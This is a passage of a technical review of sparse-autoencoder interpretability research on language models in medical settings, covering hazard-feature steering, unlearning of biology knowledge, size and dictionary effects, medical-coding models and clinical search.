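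Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensate for a change in a single layer, but they didn't test this. Another possible cause is the SAE. They trained it on 62,662 tokens, compared with 300 million for Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries. About 1,455 of its 16,384 features are active at each token, compared with a median of 57 in the Gemma dictionary used for triage. The 3,695 "significant" features are 23% of the dictionary, which suggests that many are only loosely related to hazards.

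It is also odd that the targeted edit changed nothing. Elsewhere in the study, adding a random direction to a different layer at low strength corrected seven misses and disrupted seven successes. The targeted edit may therefore have been too small to matter. For instance, if the features were already about as active in the missed cases as in the flagged ones, setting them to the flagged average would change very little.

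A different intervention had some effect on the same model. The researchers computed the average difference between the internal states for flagged and missed hazards and added it at layer 23. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 misses and disrupted four of the 65 successes. They ran out of computing time to test a random direction at that strength, but one at half the strength did more harm than good. They also tested Steerling-8B, a model built to route its computation through 33,732 labelled concepts. Changing its hazard concepts corrected 20% of misses but disrupted 53% of successes, no better than changing random concepts.

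The paper describes the contrast between the probe and the replies as a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does. That number is hard to interpret because it is the probe's AUC minus the share of hazards flagged in the replies. The original scoring also undercounted the flagged hazards, because it looked for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed advice like "contact the patient's healthcare provider". Refined scoring raised the share flagged from 45% to 73%.

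Differences in format may also have raised the probe's score. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases as test material, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that detected only the source of the text would get an AUC of about 0.83. The probe's AUC was already 0.96 at the first of the model's 28 layers, where little processing has happened, so wording or style probably accounts for much of it. Some of the information that the model supposedly failed to use may therefore have been about how the cases were written.

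### Suppressing biology features

Other researchers have changed a model's answers through single features in a neighbouring domain. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to make two small models fail questions about hazardous biology without harming their other abilities. The models were Gemma 2B, from Google's first Gemma series, and Gemma 2 2B, from its second. The questions came from a set of 1,273 on topics such as genetics and dangerous viruses.

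A model can get a multiple-choice question right by luck or because it tends to choose a certain letter, so the researchers kept only the questions that the model answered correctly under all 24 orders of the options. For Gemma 2B, this left 172 questions. The filter was imperfect, because the model still chose the right option in every order for 39 of the 172 when the researchers deleted the question and showed only the options.

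Their main example is feature 9163 in layer 9 of Gemma 2B, which fires on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. They tested its effect on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, which the model answered correctly with a probability above 99%. Setting the feature's activation to zero had no noticeable effect. They then replaced the activation with a negative number wherever the feature fired. At −5 little changed, and between −10 and −15 the probability of the right answer began to fall. By about −20, the model chose a wrong answer with a probability above 99%. The model's performance on unrelated subjects such as history and geography didn't drop even at −30.

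Setting a feature to zero removes its contribution, which tests whether the model depends on it. Setting it to −20 pushes the internal state in the opposite direction, beyond its normal range, since this feature's activations run from zero to about 11. On a token where the activation is 5, zeroing moves the state by 5 units and the negative setting moves it by 25. The change of answer shows that a strong enough push along the feature's direction can affect the output, but not that the model normally relies on the feature to answer the question.

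The direction a feature contributes may not always matter. Farrell and colleagues tested this by separating a feature's two roles, detecting something and contributing a direction. Whenever a biology feature fired, they pushed the model's state along the direction of a randomly chosen feature instead. In Gemma 2 2B, the random directions worked much worse than the biology features' own, so the directions seem to matter there, but in Gemma 2B they worked just as well. The biology features in Gemma 2B were good at finding biology text, and almost any large disturbance where they fired made the model forget the answer.

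The same thing could happen with medical features. If a strong negative setting makes a model fail medical questions but not legal ones, the feature may only have determined where the intervention was applied, and a random direction applied in the same places might cause the same failures. The random-direction test is a simple way to check this, and the result can evidently differ between two models of similar size.

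In Gemma 2 2B, suppressing ten or more features at once removed much of the tested knowledge. It harmed performance on unrelated exam subjects more than an existing method that retrains some of the model's weights did, though it seemed to do less harm to the model's predictions on web text. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) is more optimistic about the approach, and *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) also uses SAEs to guide the removal of knowledge. For models that write reports on medical images, *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (2026) selects features by their measured effect on clinical errors instead of by the text that activates them. This is sensible when the aim is control, because the feature that best detects a topic may not be the best one to intervene on.

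### Why one null result is weak evidence

If removing a medical feature doesn't change the model's answer, the model may still use the information that feature represents, for example because other features also carry it. Suppose two features each add 3 points to the right answer's lead over the alternatives, and everything else subtracts 2, leaving a lead of 4. Removing either feature reduces the lead to 1, so the answer stays the same, but removing both reduces it to −2 and the model gets the question wrong. Testing the features one at a time would suggest that neither matters.

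Checking only whether the model's answer letter changes can also miss a real effect. If the right answer leads its only rival by 6 points on the scale that the model converts into probabilities, its probability is 99.8%. If removing a feature cuts the lead to 4 points, the probability is still 98.2%. The feature supplied a third of the lead, which would show up in a measurement of the lead but not in a count of changed answers.

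The effect of removing a feature also depends on the layer and token position. Removing a medical feature at the last token of a triage prompt has no effect, because its activation there is already zero. Removing it from the clinical text in layer 29 may be too late, because the 4B model has 34 layers and could have copied the relevant information to the last token before layer 29. So even if a late layer is good for detecting medical content, removing the feature there may not show whether the model uses it.

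*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) shows that the result of an intervention can depend heavily on its size. It tested whether changing a model's internal state over the last 12 tokens of its reasoning would redirect its choice of action. Steering along a single direction produced the intended action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering along a random direction. Replacing the entire state with one from a situation in which the model preferred another action produced that action in 20.8% of cases. The steering result alone would have suggested that the state at those tokens did not affect the action.

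The missing experiment is to remove the three medical features from the 4B model while it processes the triage cases. It should measure the scores of all four options, averaged over different assignments of the letters, and compare the effect with removing equally strong random features that fire on the same tokens. The six cases in which no medical feature fires can serve as a check on the code, since removing the features there should change nothing. Repeating the removal on non-medical questions with the same layout would show whether any effect is specific to medicine.

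If the scores don't move, the next step would be to replace the model's whole internal state on the clinical text with the state from a more urgent case. Fraile Navarro and colleagues plan a similar test at the last token. If the full replacement changes the answer but removing the three features doesn't, the model uses information at that layer and position, but those features aren't essential to it. If the full replacement has no effect, the experimenter probably intervened in the wrong place and learned little about the features.

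## What small models can show about specialist domains

Suppose an experimenter searches an SAE dictionary trained on Pythia-70M and finds no feature that fires on "neuropathy". The model may be too small to have learned anything about the word. It may represent the word, but the dictionary may be too small to include a feature for it. Or the text used to train the SAE may have contained too little medicine for such a feature to form. Only the first explanation concerns the model's size. Depending on the cause, the remedy could be a larger model, a larger dictionary or more medical text in the SAE's training data.

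Published dictionaries usually differ in several ways at once, which makes them hard to compare. Pythia-70M's internal state has 512 numbers per token, so its dictionary of 32,768 features has 64 features per number. The GPT-2 Small dictionaries have 32 per number, and the smallest ones for Gemma 2 2B have about seven. Gemma 2 2B is the largest of these models, but these dictionaries are the smallest relative to the model's internal state. If their medical features look broader than those of Pythia-70M, either the model or the dictionary could be the reason.

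### The size of the model

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, studied neurons, which can be examined without first learning a dictionary of features. They compared seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on a large text collection called the Pile. They trained linear probes to detect more than 100 properties of text, such as its language, and varied the number of neurons a probe could use from 256 down to one. If one neuron identifies French text almost as well as 256 do, the model has something close to a dedicated French neuron.

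Gurnee and colleagues also looked for neurons that respond to the source of a text within the Pile. The Pile includes abstracts of medical papers from PubMed, but the source neuron they describe in detail fires on US patents. Even a neuron that fired on PubMed abstracts would be ambiguous, because it might respond to medicine or to the format of any text with the headings "Methods" and "Results".

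On average, larger models needed fewer neurons to represent a property, but this varied a lot between properties. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to read from a few neurons as the models grew. For parts of speech and compound words, model size made little difference. For some very simple properties of the text, the smallest models seemed to need the fewest neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest two opposing causes. A larger model learns rarer features, so new dedicated neurons appear. It can also divide a broad property among narrower neurons. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and words capitalized for emphasis in online posts.

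A larger model might have a neuron for neuropathy that Pythia-70M lacks, but have separate neurons for drugs, symptoms and surgery instead of one for medical text in general. It would then do worse on a test that looks for one broad medical neuron, even though it represents medicine in more detail.

The effect of a single neuron also shrinks as models get larger. Setting one French neuron to zero raised the loss (the model's prediction error) on French text by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model but by only 0.2% in the largest. The largest model has about 43 times as many neurons, and the effect was 40 times smaller. Two neurons are too few to establish a general pattern, but a small effect in a large model is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information.

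What neurons respond to also depends on their layer. In early layers, most neurons respond to many unrelated phrases. For example, one in Pythia-70M fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". But adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from the other phrases tested. An early layer could therefore represent "blood pressure" well without a neuron dedicated to it. Neurons that responded to the language or source of a whole text were mostly in the middle layers.

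The same layer number can fall at different relative depths in two models, which complicates comparisons between them. In the token-insertion tests by Ma and colleagues, more features were token-driven in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B than in layer 22 of the 12B model. But layer 22 is about 65% of the way through the smaller model and 46% of the way through the larger one, so the difference could come from depth rather than size.

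### The size of the dictionary

Even a very large dictionary of features can omit things a model has learned. O'Neill and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model than those discussed here. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but a dictionary of 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. Similarly, a missing feature for a disease would be weak evidence that the model hadn't learned about it.

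Making the dictionary larger has drawbacks. Broad features may split, and Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity tends to fall. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, measured another drawback in medical search. They used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers so that a search engine can rank passages by how similar their lists are to the question's. They trained TopK SAEs on these lists and then searched with the SAE's activations instead.

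The table shows search quality for the embedding model BGE, with 128 features active per text. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant passages are near the top of the first ten results. The SAEs were trained on CURE, a collection of biomedical literature, but not on the other two collections.

| Features in the dictionary | CURE | MIRIAD | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 59.4 | 71.8 | 34.5 |
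| 9,216 | 58.7 | 68.5 | 32.0 |
| 21,504 | 57.7 | 64.5 | 30.0 |

The smallest dictionary did best on all three. Bouchacourt and Brison attribute this kind of result to larger dictionaries fitting the training text too closely. Feature splitting could also contribute, because a question and a passage match only if they share active features. If a larger dictionary had one feature for "kidney stones" and another for the technical name, "urolithiasis", a patient's question might no longer match a research paper on the same condition.

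### The text used to train the dictionary

O'Neill and colleagues tried to get more medical detail from a dictionary without making it larger. A general SAE has to divide its features among all subjects, so they trained SAEs only on medical questions and answers, using layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Compared with Gemma Scope's general SAEs, theirs explained about 15–20% more of the variance in the model's internal states:

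$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})}{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbf{x})}$$

They also replaced the model's internal states with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text remained. If the model's loss is normally 2, rises to 10 when the states are set to zero, and is 2.4 with the reconstructions, the SAE has recovered 95% of the loss. The medical SAEs did better on this measure too.

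The medical SAEs' error was also harder to predict from the internal state with a linear formula. This suggests that these SAEs missed fewer of the directions an SAE could have learned.

The medical SAEs probably had an advantage in these tests. The paper does not specify which text the variance figures come from, but the label tests processed 49 million of the training dataset's roughly 50 million tokens. If the variance tests used the same dataset, the medical SAEs were reconstructing text they had been trained on.

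The dataset also covers only a narrow range of medical text. About 94% of its examples come from MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams. It contains no collection of hospital notes or patients' messages, and all its examples share a standard layout. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning the format of exam questions.

A fair comparison needs new text from several sources and a third SAE, trained on the same amount of text from exams in other subjects. The percentages of explained variance below are invented.

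| Test text | Medical exam SAE | General SAE | Other-subject exam SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| New medical exam questions | 80% | 65% | 77% |
| Hospital notes | 66% | 64% | 52% |
| Web pages | 45% | 70% | 47% |

In this example, the medical SAE beats the general one by 15 points on exam questions, but an SAE trained without medical questions gets most of the same benefit. On hospital notes, the medical SAE leads the general one by only two points. If it kept a large lead on hospital notes and patients' messages, that would be good evidence that it had learned more about medicine.

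Training an SAE only on medical text could also remove the feature that an experimenter is looking for. The sparsity penalty does not apply to the SAE's constant vector, $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$. If every training text is medical, that vector can represent whatever the texts all have in common, which would make a feature that fires on medicine in general unnecessary. A medical SAE may therefore be better for distinguishing a fracture from an infection, and a general SAE for distinguishing medicine from law.

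The labels suggest that the medical SAE has more specific features. O'Neill and colleagues' printed examples include "Taste Sensations", with an F1 of 0.94, and "Infectious Mononucleosis" and "Femur in Orthopedic Injuries", both with 1.00. Their examples from a general SAE, run on the same medical text, include the word "often" (0.98), forms of "get" (0.99) and the articles "a" and "an" (0.94). The printed scores average 0.95 for both SAEs, so the labels differ in subject matter rather than in how well they predict the features. The researchers also chose which examples to print.

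The texts that did not activate a feature also came from medical questions, so the "Taste Sensations" label had to distinguish among medical texts. But both printed examples contain the word "taste". Running the feature on "he couldn't tell salt from sugar" and "she has good taste in music" would show whether it responds to the sensation or the word. One feature listed as clinically relevant is labeled "Lapse Feature". Its examples are a prolapsed heart valve and a prolapsed uterus, but it may well also activate on "a lapse in her insurance".

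The paper also mentions human evaluations and steering, but gives no results for either.

### A model for coding hospital notes

A specialist model might seem a better place to look for medical features than a general one. *Beyond Label Attention* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2024) studies a 110-million-parameter version of RoBERTa that was trained on medical text and assigns billing and diagnosis codes to hospital notes. Unlike Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma, RoBERTa processes text in both directions, so its internal state at a word can reflect the words after it.

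Label attention, an existing method, is meant to highlight the words most relevant to each medical code, but it sometimes picks words like "and". For a code for wound infection, Wu and colleagues found that the model's internal state at a highlighted "and" activated a feature associated with wounds that fail to heal. Here a medical feature responded at a non-medical word, the opposite of a feature that follows a medical word wherever it appears. But the "and" was close to "wound", so the feature may have been responding to that word.

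They tested this kind of explanation on thousands of highlighted stop words (common words such as "and" or "of") by checking whether the relevant code was among the ten codes most affected by each of the word's active features. It was for 91% of the words with features from an L1 SAE and 89% with features from SPINE, an SAE with a different sparsity penalty. Random directions scored 37%, so some matches occur even without learned features.

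Wu and colleagues removed the most relevant features from the highlighted words to measure how much the features affect the codes. The middle columns show the drop in the top code's probability and the total change in the probabilities of all other codes.

| Removed from the highlighted words | Fall in top code | Change in other codes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 features | 0.837 | 2.57 | 0.326 |
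| SPINE features | 0.862 | 2.70 | 0.319 |
| Principal components | 0.834 | 2.63 | 0.318 |
| The whole word | 0.834 | 2.64 | 0.316 |
| Random directions | 0.845 | 387.90 | 0.002 |

The features clearly carry much of what the highlighted words contribute to the top code. But removing them is hardly more precise than deleting the words, since the ratio improves by only about 3%. Principal components, the directions in which the internal states vary most, do about as well. The reverse test, which kept only the relevant features, was less favourable. The top code's probability fell by 0.14 with the L1 features and 0.46 with SPINE, but did not fall with random directions. Wu and colleagues call these results mixed and do not explain them.

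A licensed physician and a medical scientist in training then judged whether the features were understandable. They saw five words in context, four that strongly activated a feature and one chosen at random, and tried to pick out the random one. They were right for 49% of L1 features and 56% of SPINE features, compared with 44% of random directions and the 20% expected from guessing.

With 100 judgments for each method, even the gap between 56% and 44% is not statistically significant. When a language model judged every feature, the difference was more reliable but still modest, with 46% for L1, 44% for SPINE and 39% for random directions. The strongest examples for random directions may often repeat the same word, which would make the odd one out easy to spot and help explain their high scores.

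Wu and colleagues also corrected an error in their first SAEs. Notes in a batch must be the same length, so software fills the shorter ones with padding tokens. The researchers had forgotten to exclude this padding from training, and only about 500 features accounted for much of the measured effect on the codes. They trained new SAEs and repeated the stop-word and removal tests. L1 and SPINE swapped ranks, but both still scored higher than the other methods.

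That makes the SAEs' lead look robust. It may also mean the tests aren't very sensitive to feature quality, because badly trained SAEs had passed them too. The padding mistake would be easy to miss in other studies, and counting how many features ever fire on real text would help catch it.

### Clinicians and medical search

Bouchacourt and Brison asked clinicians to predict activations instead of looking for an odd one out. First, they ran a detection test with a language model, using descriptions based on each feature's strongest examples in CURE. The model's predictions had a correlation with the truth of 0.44 on new texts from CURE and between 0.23 and 0.33 on five other medical collections.

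The descriptions carry over to some extent, since a random description would give a correlation of about zero. But the correlation still fell by a quarter to a half, even though every collection was about medicine or biology. A description based on research papers may be a poor guide to what a feature does on patients' questions.

Five clinicians did the same task for 30 features, with one passage each. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of the 30 passages and wrongly predicted that the feature would be inactive on the other three. This is much better than the language model's result, but the researchers drew the 30 features from the 60 with the highest automatic scores, out of 2,379. The result therefore shows that clinicians can use the best descriptions, but not how good a typical description is.

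The sample also leaves a wide margin of error, from about 73% to 98%. An average of five people is usually more accurate than one person. The clinicians worked with Doctolib, the company that ran the study. Testing non-clinicians on the same task would show how much of the success depends on medical training. Using passages about closely related conditions would make the task harder.

One advantage of search over the experiments on language models is that a feature's effect on the ranking is known exactly. The similarity between a question and a passage is calculated by multiplying each feature's activation on the question by its activation on the passage, then adding the products. One example question is which laboratory tests newborn babies need while taking retinoids (drugs related to vitamin A), and how often.

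| Feature | Question | Wrong passage, ranked 4th | Right passage, ranked 23rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.183 | 0.306 | 0 |
| Retinoids | 0.400 | 0.375 | 0.248 |
| Surveillance | 0.220 | 0.229 | 0 |
| Infant health | 0.400 | 0 | 0.109 |

These four features add 0.26 to the wrong passage's similarity and 0.14 to the right one's. The wrong passage is about acne patients and never mentions babies. The right one recommends blood fat and liver tests every three months, but doesn't contain the words "laboratory" or "monitoring". The two features that should activate on its subject don't, which is partly why it ranks 23rd. This explanation is useful because it identifies a failure of coverage, which can also affect a medical feature in a language model.

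The label "pandemic impact" is also doubtful. Its feature activates on a question about how kidney stones affect quality of life, although the question doesn't mention a pandemic. The feature may respond to the impact of any illness.

Bouchacourt and Brison trained the SAE partly to bring questions closer to their relevant passages, so some of its features may reflect that goal rather than what the original embedding model represents. Medical training also didn't guarantee better results on CURE, a different set of medical texts. The specialist embedding model they tested, a version of BGE trained further on clinical text, scored 52.5, slightly below BGE's 53.1.

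### Larger models, law and clinical use

The tests carry over to larger models more easily than the results do. Some problems appear across a range of sizes. Karne saw features miss translated text in Gemma 3 models from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, and Heap and colleagues found convincing labels for random models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. But a feature's number, its firing rate and the effect of removing it have to be measured again in the larger model. Gurnee and colleagues warn that even the test data may not transfer well, because a larger model may use more specific features. A set of prompts about "disease" could be adequate for Pythia-70M but too coarse for Gemma 3 12B.

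Good controls also take less time to run on small models. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), which argues for using SAEs in medicine, estimates that training an SAE on tens of billions of tokens typically takes 500 to 3,000 hours on a graphics processor. Wu and colleagues could train theirs in about 15 minutes after storing the model's internal states. At that speed, an experimenter could train ten SAEs from different random seeds in an afternoon, then repeat the work on a model with random weights.

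For other domains, the same confounds apply, but the examples have to change. The table suggests some for law.

| Part of the test | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word with a technical sense | "discharge" | "consideration", something given in return for a promise |
| Plain wording | "His heart was racing" | "My landlord won't give back my deposit" |
| Format that could explain the response | Case report | Judgment with numbered paragraphs and citations |
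| Same format, different subject | Bridge inspection | Rules of a chess tournament |

Law varies by country much more than anatomy does. A feature that fires on American judgments but not Scottish ones may be responding to the citations of one legal system. The patent neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found would be a good first case, since patents combine legal phrases, technical subjects and a rigid format. If the neuron stays active on a magazine article about an invention described in a patent, the format can't fully explain its activity.

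The argument for using SAEs in medicine is that they could help people investigate a model's mistakes. The 2026 paper suggests that if a model recommends an unsafe drug, the model's features might show whether it ignored an allergy in the patient's notes or learned a false association. The paper also cites a study of medical coding, apparently the one by Wu and colleagues, as evidence that SAEs explain a model better than attention does. That study's stop-word results support this claim, but its ablations and human ratings support it only weakly.

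The paper is fairly cautious. It treats SAEs as tools for auditing a model after the fact, and accepts that they can't establish that a recommendation is correct or safe. This caution fits the more sceptical evidence. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE features gave no overall advantage over ordinary probes. Basu and colleagues steered hazard-related features and corrected none of the missed hazards, though their SAE had serious weaknesses.

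Physicians may also label the same feature differently. A feature that fires on "chest pain", "ST segment" and "troponin" could be called "myocardial infarction" (heart attack) by one physician and "unstable angina" by another. The paper recommends keeping every physician's label, reporting how often they agree and asking a senior colleague only about cases that stay unclear. Some disagreements can also be tested by comparing the feature's activations on notes that differ only in troponin level. Troponin, a protein released by damaged heart muscle, rises in myocardial infarction but not in unstable angina, so a feature for myocardial infarction should activate more strongly when the note reports raised troponin, and a feature for unstable angina when it reports normal troponin.

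The drug allergy example shows why coverage matters in clinical use. Suppose the notes include "penicillin brings her out in hives", the model recommends penicillin, and its allergy feature is inactive. The model may have failed to detect the allergy, or the feature may fire only on the word "allergic". Changing the note to "she is allergic to penicillin" would help distinguish these possibilities. If the feature now fires but the model still recommends penicillin, the inactive feature does not fully explain the mistake.
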